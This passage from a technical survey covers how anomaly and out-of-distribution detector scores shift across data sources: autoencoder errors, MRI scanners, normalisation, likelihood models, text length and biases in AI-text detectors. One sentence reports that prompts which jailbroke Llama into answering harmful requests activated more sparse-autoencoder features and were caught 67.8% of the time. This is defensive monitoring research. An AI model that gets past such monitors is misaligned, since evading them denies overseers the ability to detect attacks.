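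Adjusting the overall scale cannot remove the bias. Each image in the experiment was already scaled so that its pixels summed to one, and large values still dominated within each image. In one example that Finke and colleagues followed through training, the network reconstructed the four brightest pixels very well after about 100 passes through the data but still failed to reconstruct most of the dimmer ones. They therefore tried functions that brighten dim pixels relative to bright ones, then rescaled the images to the same sum. The table gives the AUROC in both directions.

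| Change to pixel values | Trained on QCD jets, top jets as anomalies | Trained on top jets, QCD jets as anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 36.5% |
| Square root | 91.9% | 56.6% |
| Logarithm | 84.0% | 66.2% |
| Fourth root | 74.4% | 68.6% |
| All non-zero pixels made equal | 40.4% | 70.4% |

The fourth root is a less fair compromise than its results make it seem, because it reversed the bias. Images with few non-zero pixels now tended to have higher errors. QCD jets usually have fewer non-zero pixels than top jets, so they looked anomalous. None of the networks trained on top jets beat a trivial detector that only looked for images with few non-zero pixels. A change in preprocessing can therefore determine which of two sources gets the higher errors, whatever the network has learned.

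Making the network better at copying is not a safe remedy either, because a network that copied every input perfectly would be useless as a detector, as Finke and colleagues point out. They recommend swapping the normal and anomalous classes as a routine test. An operator with two sources can run a similar test by training one autoencoder on each source and comparing their errors on both sources. If the same source has lower errors under both networks, the difference comes at least partly from the inputs themselves, and giving that source a larger share of the training data will not remove it.

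### Evidence from brain scanners

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is a hard case for reconstruction error because its brightness values have no standard unit. Photographs usually have a fixed range, such as 0 to 255, but the range of an MRI scan varies with the scanner and its settings, as *IterMask3D* notes.

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, tested six detectors on scans from many sites. The training data included 2,976 T1-weighted scans (a common type) of healthy people, taken on six scanners. For each detector, they chose the threshold that gave the best overlap between flagged areas and real lesions in a validation set. They then applied that threshold unchanged to scans of three groups of healthy people and measured the share of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) it flagged.

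Every detector's false-alarm rate differed across the three groups. The rates were generally highest on scans from weaker 1.5-tesla machines and lowest on a dataset that resembled the training scans. Frotscher and colleagues attribute the high rates to the 1.5-tesla scans' lower image quality (noise) and their scarcity in the training data (training share). The comparison cannot separate these two effects, and the groups may also have differed in age and sex.

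Within a single dataset of healthy adults, all the detectors flagged more healthy tissue in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. A hospital that sees mostly elderly patients could therefore have a higher false-alarm rate than another hospital with an identical scanner. Adding more healthy training scans improved overall performance only modestly, which suggests that more data won't reliably even out the errors.

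Detectors that compare neural-network features instead of the image itself were less affected by unfamiliar scanners. In scans with large stroke lesions, most reconstruction-based detectors marked the lesions significantly less accurately when the scans came from an unfamiliar scanner. The feature-based detectors were largely unaffected, except for one that reconstructs the features with an autoencoder. Some feature-based detectors still had very different false-alarm rates in the three healthy groups, so using features did not make it safe to apply a single threshold to all three.

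Changing which images a detector compares can reduce noise that depends on the scanner and its settings. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking scans before radiotherapy. One network compresses a scan into tokens and rebuilds it. A second network hides some of the tokens and replaces them with typical ones to produce a "healed" version of the scan. For pelvic scans, nearly all from one machine, the method compares the original with the healed version. For brain scans from several machines, it compares the rebuilt version with the healed one to reduce scanner-dependent noise.

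The change works because both versions have passed through the same network, so fine noise that the network cannot reproduce is missing from both. But an anomaly that the network cannot reproduce would be missing from both too, so this part of the score would not detect it. Kadhim and colleagues add a separate measure of how unexpected the tokens are, which may catch some of these cases. Their detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on real pelvic anomalies and 0.81 on brain anomalies. The two tests differ in anatomy, anomalies and settings, so these figures do not show how much the changed comparison helped.

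### Dividing by the energy of the input

A common remedy for differences in gain is to divide the error by the energy of the input:

$$s(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2} .$$

If the gain doubles both the signal and the noise, the squared reconstruction error and the input energy both quadruple, so the score stays the same. But the noise level often does not depend on the signal, for example when the noise comes from the sensor's electronics. Dividing by the energy then moves the false alarms to quiet inputs.

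Suppose the network copies the signal perfectly and the noise always has an energy of 0.1. At a signal energy of 10, the ratio is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. At a signal energy of 0.5, it is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. In silence, the whole input is noise and the ratio is 100%. The table adds a loud input containing a fault with an energy of 1.0, and the network can copy none of the fault.

| Input | Total energy | Error | Error divided by energy | Error divided by energy plus 5 |
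|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, ordinary | 10.1 | 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Quiet, ordinary | 0.6 | 0.1 | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| Silent, ordinary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | 2.0% |
| Loud, with fault | 11.1 | 1.1 | 9.9% | 6.8% |

The fault is easy to detect from the plain error, which is 11 times as large for the faulty input as for any ordinary input. After the division, the faulty input scores lower than an ordinary quiet one, so any threshold that flags it also flags quiet inputs. The division makes the score worse here because the sources differ in loudness but not in noise.

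Adding a constant to the denominator reduces this problem. With a constant of 5, as in the last column, the fault again has the highest score by a wide margin. However, the score no longer fully corrects for gain. If doubling the gain also doubles the noise, the loud ordinary input's score rises only from 0.7% to 0.9%, but the quiet one's triples from 1.8% to 5.4%. An operator can choose the constant by plotting the scores of ordinary inputs against their energy and looking for a value that keeps the typical score roughly the same at all energies.

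### Standardising each source separately

Another remedy adjusts the inputs before they reach the autoencoder. For each source, the software subtracts the mean $\mu_k$ of its measurements and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} .$$

When each sensor's signal is normalised separately, two sensors that record the same signal with different gains and offsets produce identical inputs. Separate normalisation also keeps high-amplitude sources from having more weight in the training average.

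The effect of standardisation on reconstruction error depends on which data supply the mean and standard deviation. Suppose the vibration of a healthy pump has a mean of 2.0 millimetres per second and a standard deviation of 0.5. A worn bearing then doubles every reading, which raises the mean to 4.0 and the standard deviation to 1.0. If the software standardises each recording by its own mean and standard deviation, the faulty recording becomes identical to a healthy one, so no autoencoder can detect the fault.

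Normalising with values saved from a healthy period keeps the fault visible, because the new readings have a standardised mean of (4.0 − 2.0)/0.5 = 4 instead of the 0 expected for healthy readings. But if the bearing was already worn when the operator collected those values, the worn state becomes the standard for that pump. If the software keeps updating the values from recent recordings, a slow change will gradually become part of the standard too.

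Normalising with saved values also produces an alarm when someone replaces the amplifier with one that has twice the gain. The readings are then identical to those from the worn bearing, so the operator cannot distinguish the two events under any normalisation. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as a maintenance record or a test signal of known strength.

Standardisation also turns small changes into large values when a source's readings hardly vary. If a temperature sensor in a cold store has a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, a harmless change of 0.1 degrees becomes a standardised value of 10. A lower limit on $\sigma_k$ prevents this, as the constant does in the energy ratio.

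Where a changed level could be a fault, two scores are a practical compromise. The autoencoder checks the shape of each recording after the recording is standardised by its own values, and a separate check compares the original mean and standard deviation with the usual range for that source. Both checks produce false alarms, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

### Comparing an input with its neighbours

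Normalising the input does not remove differences in complexity. *ARES* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2022) instead corrects the reconstruction error. It gives the example of a factory that is busy on weekdays and idle at weekends. Weekday recordings are complex and have high errors even when nothing is wrong. At the weekend, even a little activity would be suspicious, but it barely raises the error.

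They found similar differences in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after training an autoencoder on all ten digits. The digit 1 had much lower errors than most other digits. An error of 0.06 would be high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8. Errors also varied among images of the same digit, so even a separate threshold for each digit would leave some differences uncorrected.

ARES needs no source labels. For each new input, it finds the 10 training inputs whose codes in the autoencoder are most similar and subtracts their median error from the new input's error:

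$$r(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 - \operatorname*{median}_{n \in N(x)} \lVert n - \hat{n} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N(x)$ is the set of neighbours. An error of 0.1 stands out if the neighbours' errors are around 0.02, but is normal if they are around 0.06. The full score adds half of a density score, which is high when the new input's code lies in a sparser region than the codes of its neighbours.

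The main test, on MNIST, treated each digit in turn as the anomaly and the other nine as normal. ARES raised the average AUROC from 80.04% for the plain reconstruction error to 93.25%. Goodge and colleagues also tested the two parts of ARES separately, on MNIST and on other data. The table shows the AUROC in four of their tests.

| Ordinary data | Plain error | Error minus neighbours' median | Density alone | ARES |
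|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten digits | 80.04% | 81.96% | 93.23% | 93.25% |
| One digit | 96.96% | 97.21% | 91.59% | 97.89% |
| Electric motor currents, all classes but one | 57.28% | 62.66% | 70.46% | 69.78% |
| Milling machine, one of two datasets | 71.19% | 68.69% | 87.08% | 89.52% |

Comparing reconstruction errors with those of neighbours contributed less than two percentage points on the nine digits. Nearly all of the gain came from the density score, which does not use the reconstruction error. The main result is therefore good evidence for adding a density score, but weak evidence for correcting the error.

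One likely reason is that subtraction corrects only the level of the errors. Goodge and colleagues observed that errors also vary more among inputs whose neighbours have high errors. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.005 in one region and 0.02 in another, an excess of 0.03 is six standard deviations in the first but only one and a half in the second, yet subtraction gives both the same score. Dividing by the local standard deviation as well would correct this, and z-scores calibrate whole sources in the same way.

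Another weakness is that the neighbours come from the training set, so their errors may be lower than those of new ordinary inputs. If this effect is stronger for some sources than for others, part of the original difference between sources remains. Taking the neighbours from a separate calibration set would avoid this problem.

ARES is also sensitive to anomalies hidden among the ordinary data. In the test with nine digits, adding anomalies equal to 0.5% of the training set cut the AUROC from 93.25% to 68.38%, and adding 1% cut it to 52.38%, close to guessing. Using 500 neighbours instead of 10 raised the AUROC at 1% to 68.91%, but lowered it to 89.68% on clean data. In brain imaging, according to *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of research since 2018, detection can be significantly impaired when just 3% of the supposedly healthy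 training scans are diseased. An operator who can't check every ordinary input should at least check those with the highest errors in each source.

### Sparse autoencoders for language models

Recent work applies reconstruction error to the internal activations of language models, the long lists of numbers that represent each token. A sparse autoencoder turns these activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and rebuilds the activations from them. Researchers developed the method to find features that people can interpret, but the difference between the original and rebuilt activations also provides a reconstruction error.

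Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine that error with a measure of unusual features. If $x$ is the vector of activations for a token, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $Dz$ is the rebuilt vector, their energy score is

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i} .$$

The constant $s$ is the sparse autoencoder's median reconstruction error on its training data, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. This score is unrelated to the energy computed from a classifier's logits.

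The logarithm gives rare features a high weight. A feature that is active on 1% of the training examples has a weight of 4.6, one active on 20% has a weight of 1.4, and one active on half has a weight of zero. A source's share of the training data therefore affects the weights of its features. If old plays make up 1% of the training text and a feature for archaic verbs is active only in them, every ordinary old play will activate a feature with a weight of 4.6. Both $s$ and $p_i$ describe the training data as a whole, so they don't adjust the score to a particular source.

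Suresh and colleagues say the constants put the two parts of the score on a similar scale, but this is worth checking before using the formula. Read literally, the formula makes the first part about 1 for a typical training token, so an energy in the hundreds would come almost entirely from the second part.

Suresh and colleagues tested the score on a small language model trained only on simple, correctly spelled children's stories written by a computer. They averaged the energy over each text sample, which also limits the effect of input length. The table shows the mean for different kinds of text.

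| Text | Mean energy | Difference from training text |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, as in training | 527.9 | 0 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 | +30.1 |
| The same stories with typos in 50% of words | 568.7 | +40.8 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 | +72.5 |

Clean Shakespeare has a higher average energy score than children's stories with a typo in every second word. Unusual style and corrupted input both raise the score. Both are OOD for this small model, and Suresh and colleagues treat them that way. But a theatre archive might send Shakespeare to a deployed model every day, and then only corrupted text should raise an alarm. Any threshold low enough to catch a typo-filled story with an average score is well below the average for Shakespeare.

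Suresh and colleagues suggest setting the threshold a certain number of standard deviations above the mean for the training text. They tested this on stories with typos in 80% of the words. The table lists their false-alarm and detection rates next to the false-alarm rates that a normal distribution would give.

| Threshold above the training mean | False-alarm rate | False-alarm rate for a normal distribution | Detection rate |
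|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 29.7% | 30.9% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 14.8% | 15.9% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 88.6% |

The false-alarm rates stay close to those of a normal distribution, at least for this single, very uniform source. A threshold of two standard deviations gave the best overall accuracy, but Suresh and colleagues note that the best threshold depends on the type and strength of the change. When only 20% of the words had typos, the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.815. If the scores of clean and corrupted texts were both normally distributed with the same spread, the two-standard-deviation threshold would catch only about 23% of these milder cases.

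The published figures also allow a rough estimate for the other styles. The detection rates in the table fit a normal distribution centred about 3.7 standard deviations above the training mean. If the energy rises in proportion to the share of words with typos, one standard deviation is about 18 points. Modern poetry would then lie about 1.7 standard deviations above that mean and Shakespeare about 4. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean would flag almost all of the Shakespeare samples and perhaps 40% of the poetry, compared with 2.3% of the stories. This assumes that scores vary about as much within each style as among the stories.

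The energy score performed well against two alternatives at detecting typos. At 20% typos, the model's entropy (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) had an AUROC of 0.573, and the Mahalanobis distance had one of 0.762. The energy score had almost no correlation with either, so it carries different information. But the comparison used only clean and corrupted versions of one source, so it doesn't show which score would be most stable across several sources.

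Suresh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model trained on varied text. The mean energy of the children's stories was 771.8 without typos and 858.9 with typos in 80% of the words, and the scores of the two groups overlapped more than they did with the small model. They suggest that the larger model's training data contained many typos.

Attacks can have a similar effect. In Llama, prompts that got the model to answer harmful requests activated more features than prompts that failed. A detector based on the number of extra features classified these prompts correctly 67.8% of the time. An alarm from such a detector could therefore be caused by an attack, damaged text or an unfamiliar kind of writing, and someone would have to read the input to find out which.

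Two other detectors from 2026 use sparse autoencoders on images but do not use the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) measures the angle between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) takes the main features of the predicted class, divides their strengths by their sum and compares the resulting proportions with those of the class. Multiplying all the features by the same number changes neither score, so both avoid the problem of scale, but they lose the level, as standardised recordings do. Oh and colleagues found that OOD images activate the main features of their predicted class more weakly than ordinary images do, and dividing by the sum discards that difference.

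For images, knowing which layers of the network detect an input best may help to distinguish corruption from a change in style. Karmacharya and colleagues found that corrupted photographs were easier to detect from earlier layers, while artistic renditions of familiar objects were easiest to detect from the final layer. Their detector averages the layers into one score, which loses this distinction. In the small language model, Suresh and colleagues found that all eight layers identified largely the same texts as corrupted, but they did not compare the layers on Shakespeare or poetry.

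## How likelihood, distance and classifier scores change with the source

Ordinary inputs from different sources also score differently under detectors that don't use reconstruction. Likelihood scores depend on how complex an input is, and distances are larger for sources with few reference examples. A classifier may produce larger outputs for some classes than for others. More training data reduces some of these differences but not all.

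### Why simple inputs receive high likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that generative models can assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to ID ones. They trained Glow, a model that computes an exact probability density for each image, on CIFAR-10 and measured the negative log-likelihood of new images in bits per dimension (the total divided by the 3,072 colour values in an image). Lower scores mean higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, while house numbers averaged 2.389. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits lower scores than new pictures of clothing (1.833 against 2.958). However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to new pictures of house numbers.

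Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal with a formula from 2022 that compares the average scores of ID and OOD inputs. For a single source whose inputs follow the distribution $P_k$, the same algebra gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_k}[-\log p(x)] = H(P_k) + D(P_k \,\Vert\, p) .$$

The entropy $H(P_k)$ measures how unpredictable the source's inputs are, even with a perfect model. The divergence $D(P_k \Vert p)$ is the amount that the model's poor fit to that source adds to the expected negative log-likelihood. A model trained on CIFAR-10 fits images of house numbers badly, so their divergence is large, but their entropy is so much lower than that of CIFAR-10 images that the sum is still smaller. Training can't reduce the entropy, just as it can't reduce the noise floor in reconstruction error.

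A simple model that treats every colour value as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 shows the same effect. Apart from a constant, each value $x$ adds $x^2/2$ to the score. This term averages 0.5 for ordinary images, 0.125 for a low-contrast image with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0 for a flat grey image. The grey image therefore has the highest likelihood of any image, although the model would practically never generate one.

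Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested this dependence by averaging the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose steadily as the images became simpler. Across their datasets, likelihood and compressed file size had a correlation below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10, so file size alone would have detected OOD images about as well as the model did.

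A camera facing an empty corridor will therefore tend to score lower than one facing a crowded street, and an unusual object in the corridor may not raise the score to the street's usual level. Sensor noise also affects scores. Kim and Yoon added random noise to images of house numbers and scored them with Glow. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, the AUROC rose from very low to nearly 100%, although the images still showed the same house numbers. Two cameras that differ only in sensor noise could need quite different thresholds.

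Reversals seem to be much rarer in tabular data. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a likelihood score on 47 tabular datasets, where its average AUROC of 85.8% was the best of 14 methods. They attribute the rarity of reversals to tabular data having fewer features (usually under 100) and weaker correlations between them. They count a reversal only when every detector that beats the likelihood score does so by a clear margin, so a single near tie rules one out. This definition is strict, but the average AUROC does not depend on it. An operator who monitors a few dozen sensor readings has less reason to worry about a reversal, though machines with more variable readings will still have higher scores.

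### Correcting likelihood for complexity

Serrà and colleagues proposed subtracting an estimate of complexity from the score:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x) ,$$

where $L(x)$ is the size in bits of the image after lossless compression, for example as a PNG file. (They divide both terms by the number of colour values.) The table shows the AUROC with and without the correction for Glow and for PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. Both models learned from CIFAR-10.

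| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

The correction fixes the reversal on house numbers but helps much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose photographs show everyday objects like those in CIFAR-10. The last row should be close to 50% because its images are ID, but Serrà and colleagues compared them with the training images, and under Glow the new images had the higher corrected score 61.8% of the time. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that passed 95% of the training images would flag about 11% of new ID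 images. Serrà and colleagues list a threshold based on training scores as one option, but a separate calibration set would avoid this problem.

The correction does not put all sources on the same level either. Let $R_k$ be the average number of bits by which the compressed file exceeds the entropy of source $k$. The entropy then cancels, and the average corrected score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_k}[S(x)] = D(P_k \,\Vert\, p) - R_k .$$

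Suppose two sources have entropies of 3.0 and 2.0 bits per dimension, and the model's divergence from each is 0.2. Their average likelihood scores are then 3.2 and 2.2. If the compressor uses 0.5 bits more than the entropy on the first source and 0.9 more on the second, subtracting the compressed length gives corrected averages of −0.3 and −0.7. This shrinks the gap from 1.0 to 0.4, but a shared threshold could still flag one source far more often than the other.

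Another correction subtracts the log-likelihood under a second generative model, trained on altered inputs. Anything that both models predict equally well, such as a plain background, should cancel. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested these likelihood ratios on images of house numbers at different brightness levels. With one kind of training alteration, the AUROC was 29.6% at a fifth of the original brightness, 91.3% at the original and 74.9% at 1.8 times the original. With another, it fell from 99.5% for the darkest images to 31.2% for the brightest. A difference in camera exposure could therefore determine whether the detector works.

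Researchers have since tried other measures of simplicity. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) mentions one, local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which an input can vary. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects likelihoods from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It adapted the correction to these models. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the established corrections for reducing a whole model to one or a few numbers.

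Kim and Yoon's remedy measures how similar an input's features are to those of stored ID examples, adds more noise to less similar inputs, and then computes the likelihood. Detection was about as good when they gave the model only the noise, without the image. In that case, all the information about the image must come from the similarity measure, and the likelihood reflects only how strong the noise is. The method is therefore better understood as a distance score, and it depends on its reference examples as other distance scores do.

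### How length changes a text's score

Text detectors often average the negative log-likelihood over the tokens in an input. If the token scores are independent and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the mean of $n$ scores has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Averages therefore vary more for short texts than for long ones, even when their tokens are equally ordinary. The table assumes $\sigma = 1$ and a normal distribution. It shows the effect of a threshold 0.5 above the ordinary mean, and the threshold needed for a 5% false-alarm rate.

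| Tokens | Standard deviation of the average | False-alarm rate at 0.5 above the mean | Threshold for 5%, above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 5.7% | 0.52 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.6% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.10 | almost 0 | 0.16 |

The threshold of 0.5 suits ten-token messages but misses anomalies in long ones. An anomalous 100-token text with an expected average 0.4 above normal is four standard deviations above the mean for ordinary texts of that length, but it would fall below the threshold and go undetected about 84% of the time. A threshold of 0.16 would catch 99% of such texts.

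Token scores are usually skewed, with a few very surprising words, so the normal distribution is only approximate for short texts. If token scores followed an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the false-alarm rate at ten tokens would be 7.0% instead of 5.7%.

Independence is a bigger simplification, because all the words in a text share an author and a topic. If every pair of token scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

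$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}} .$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, the false-alarm rates become 9.5% at 10 tokens and 2.0% at 100. The rate never falls below about 1.3% at any length, because averaging over more tokens reduces chance differences between words but not lasting differences between texts. Length-dependent thresholds should therefore be set using ordinary texts of each length rather than the square-root rule alone.

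Length can also change the average itself. A language model has little context for the first words of a text, so they tend to get higher scores. If the first 20 tokens each score 1 point too high, the average rises by 1 point for a 20-token text but by only 0.1 for a 200-token text. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ignore the first 50 tokens of every document to make their averages more stable. A customer whose messages have only 30 tokens can't do this.

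Summing token scores instead of averaging them makes the differences between sources worse. If ordinary texts have a mean token score of 3, a 10-token text would score about 30 and a 100-token text about 300, so a shared threshold would mainly separate texts by length.

### Writers and writing conditions

Some of the best evidence on how text scores vary between groups of people comes from detectors of machine-written text. Their task is related to OOD detection, but it is to identify what produced a text rather than whether the text resembles some reference data. Many of these detectors flag text with low perplexity, which is the exponential of the average token score and is low when text is predictable. A group with unusually predictable writing would therefore get more false alarms from such a detector but fewer from an OOD detector.

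In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL (English-language exam) essays from a Chinese forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to 11.8%. When they had it simplify the word choices in the American essays, the share rose to 56.7%.

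ChatGPT had edited both sets of essays, so the flags on them were not entirely false alarms. But machine editing alone can't explain why detectors flagged one set less often after the edits and the other more often, which suggests that predictable wording was the cause. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

Al Ali and colleagues found the opposite for perplexity in Czech. Essays by non-native speakers had higher average token scores than essays by native pupils, 3.48 against 3.19. A limited vocabulary lowers the score, but grammatical errors raise it, and the errors had the larger effect in Czech, perhaps because its word endings are more complex. Scores also varied between kinds of text. Al Ali and colleagues found that scores roughly follow a normal distribution, so one can estimate the effect of a shared threshold from their means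 and standard deviations. The table applies thresholds that flag 5% of a general collection of published Czech texts.

| Human-written Czech texts | Average token score (standard deviation) | Flagged if high scores raise an alarm | Flagged if low scores raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published texts | 3.30 (0.27) | 5% | 5% |
| Essays by non-native speakers | 3.48 (0.57) | 32% | 14% |
| Essays by native pupils | 3.19 (0.49) | 13% | 25% |
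| Online news | 2.82 (0.36) | 0.5% | 54% |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.40 (0.30) | almost 0 | 94% |
| Thesis abstracts from 2020–2021 | 2.34 (0.36) | almost 0 | 92% |

An OOD detector with this threshold would flag nearly a third of the non-native essays but hardly any Wikipedia articles, even those with unusual content. A detector that flagged scores at the opposite extreme would flag nearly all the Wikipedia articles and thesis abstracts. The kind of text matters more here than the writer's native language. Both groups of essays exceed 5% in both columns because their scores vary more than those of published texts.

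Detectors that do not rely on perplexity can also behave differently across sources. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native speakers in three Czech detectors. But a commercial one, whose output was practically unrelated to perplexity, still flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays from 2023 and none of the American essays. Another detector initially seemed to favour native pupils, correctly classifying 71.6% of their essays. The pupils' files contained a special space character, and replacing it with a normal space cut the figure to 42.4%, below the 52.4% for non-native writers.

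In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) used a regression to separate the effects of writer group from those of perplexity and length. They tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school pupils and compared groups by gender, race, economic status and whether the pupil was learning English. Only 12 of the 64 combinations of detector and characteristic showed a statistically significant and substantial effect, and the directions were mixed. Most consistently, detectors were more likely to flag essays by English learners, though not all of them were. Since the regression adjusts for perplexity, predictable wording is unlikely to fully explain this effect.

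A writer's English proficiency may matter more than their native language. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) tested three detectors on 1,426 English essays by German and Spanish speakers. All three did worst on beginners' essays and improved as the writers' proficiency increased.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, kept the writer and topic constant by comparing 135,389 documents, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays, before and after professional editing. In the documents written before ChatGPT, editing cut one detector's false-alarm rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%, so polished English does not affect all detectors in the same way. The rates for unedited documents ranged from 0 to 100% across 13 detectors, but this range is weak evidence about writers because the study converted every score to a scale from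 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without calibrating the threshold for each detector. The four detectors based on simple token statistics flagged at least 99.8% of the documents, which suggests that 0.5 was the wrong threshold for them.

Writing conditions can change scores even when a machine writes every text. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, had the same models write Russian texts on the same tasks and changed only the wording of the instructions. Three measures of machine-likeness fell and a fourth rose. In one case, removing emphasis markers changed which lines the software treated as headings and turned a confident "machine" verdict into "human", although the words stayed the same. Kirichenko also found that, in a typical test, a document's source alone was enough to separate human from machine texts perfectly, so a detector evaluated on such a collection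 could get an excellent result by recognising the source.

Differences between groups can also be small but real. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a 2019 detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged, and posts from the autism forums were shorter on average. But when they cut every post to exactly 300 words, the rates were still 1.7% and 1.2%. Perplexity was nearly the same in both groups, so it does not explain the gap either.

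### Distances when reference data are sparse

A distance score compares an input with reference examples, so it depends on how many references come from the same source. In a simple example, the features of source A lie along a line of length 1 with 1,000 evenly spaced references, and those of source B lie along another line of the same length with only 10. The fifth-nearest reference is typically about 0.0025 away from an ordinary input in A and 0.25 away in B. An anomaly in A with a distance of 0.1 would be at 40 times the usual distance, but a threshold high enough to accept ordinary inputs from B would accept it too.

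In general, if $m$ references spread evenly over a region with $d$ dimensions, the distance to the $k$-th nearest one is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^{1/d} .$$

Having 100 times fewer references increases the distance to the $k$th nearest reference tenfold in two dimensions, by 58% in ten and by 10% in fifty. The smaller increases in high dimensions can still matter, because ordinary distances also vary less there. With evenly spread references, the standard deviation of these distances is only about $1/(d\sqrt{k})$ of their mean. For $k = 50$ and ten dimensions, that is 1.4%, so an increase of 58% would put practically every ordinary input from the sparse source above the threshold. Real features are less evenly spread, so the increase is smaller relative to ordinary variation. Local-density normalisation, which compares a distance with the typical spacing nearby,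 is meant to remove the effect of having fewer references.

The score can also mislead when $k$ is larger than the number of references from a source. If a source has only 20 references and $k$ is 50, at least 30 of the 50 nearest must come from other sources. The score then measures how far the source lies from the others, and every ordinary input from that source may look unusual. An operator should check that even the smallest source has many more than $k$ references.

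The Mahalanobis distance needs enough data to estimate the spread of the features in every direction. Suppose there are 50 normally distributed features. With perfect estimates, the squared distance of a new ordinary input would average 50. With estimates from 1,000 references it averages about 53, and with estimates from 100 references about 104. The squared distances of those 100 references average only 49.5, because the estimates fit them too closely. A threshold based on these distances would flag nearly all new inputs.

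Estimating one spread for all sources together avoids most of this inflation but flags more inputs from sources that vary more than the rest. For a single feature, a threshold that flags 5% of inputs from a source with standard deviation 1 flags 33% of inputs from a source with the same mean and standard deviation 2.

### Classifier outputs on different scales

A classifier can be accurate and still produce much larger logits for one source than for another. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to all the logits for an input doesn't change it. The same constant does shift the energy and maximum-logit scores, so the loss doesn't keep these scores at the same level across sources.

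An image's contrast can also affect the logits. Suppose a network gives an image logits of 10, 4 and 2, and halving the contrast halves all three (as it would in a simple network without bias terms). The predicted class stays the same, and its softmax probability falls only from 99.7% to 93.6%. But the energy rises from −10.0 to −5.1, so an energy threshold of −7 would flag the low-contrast image.

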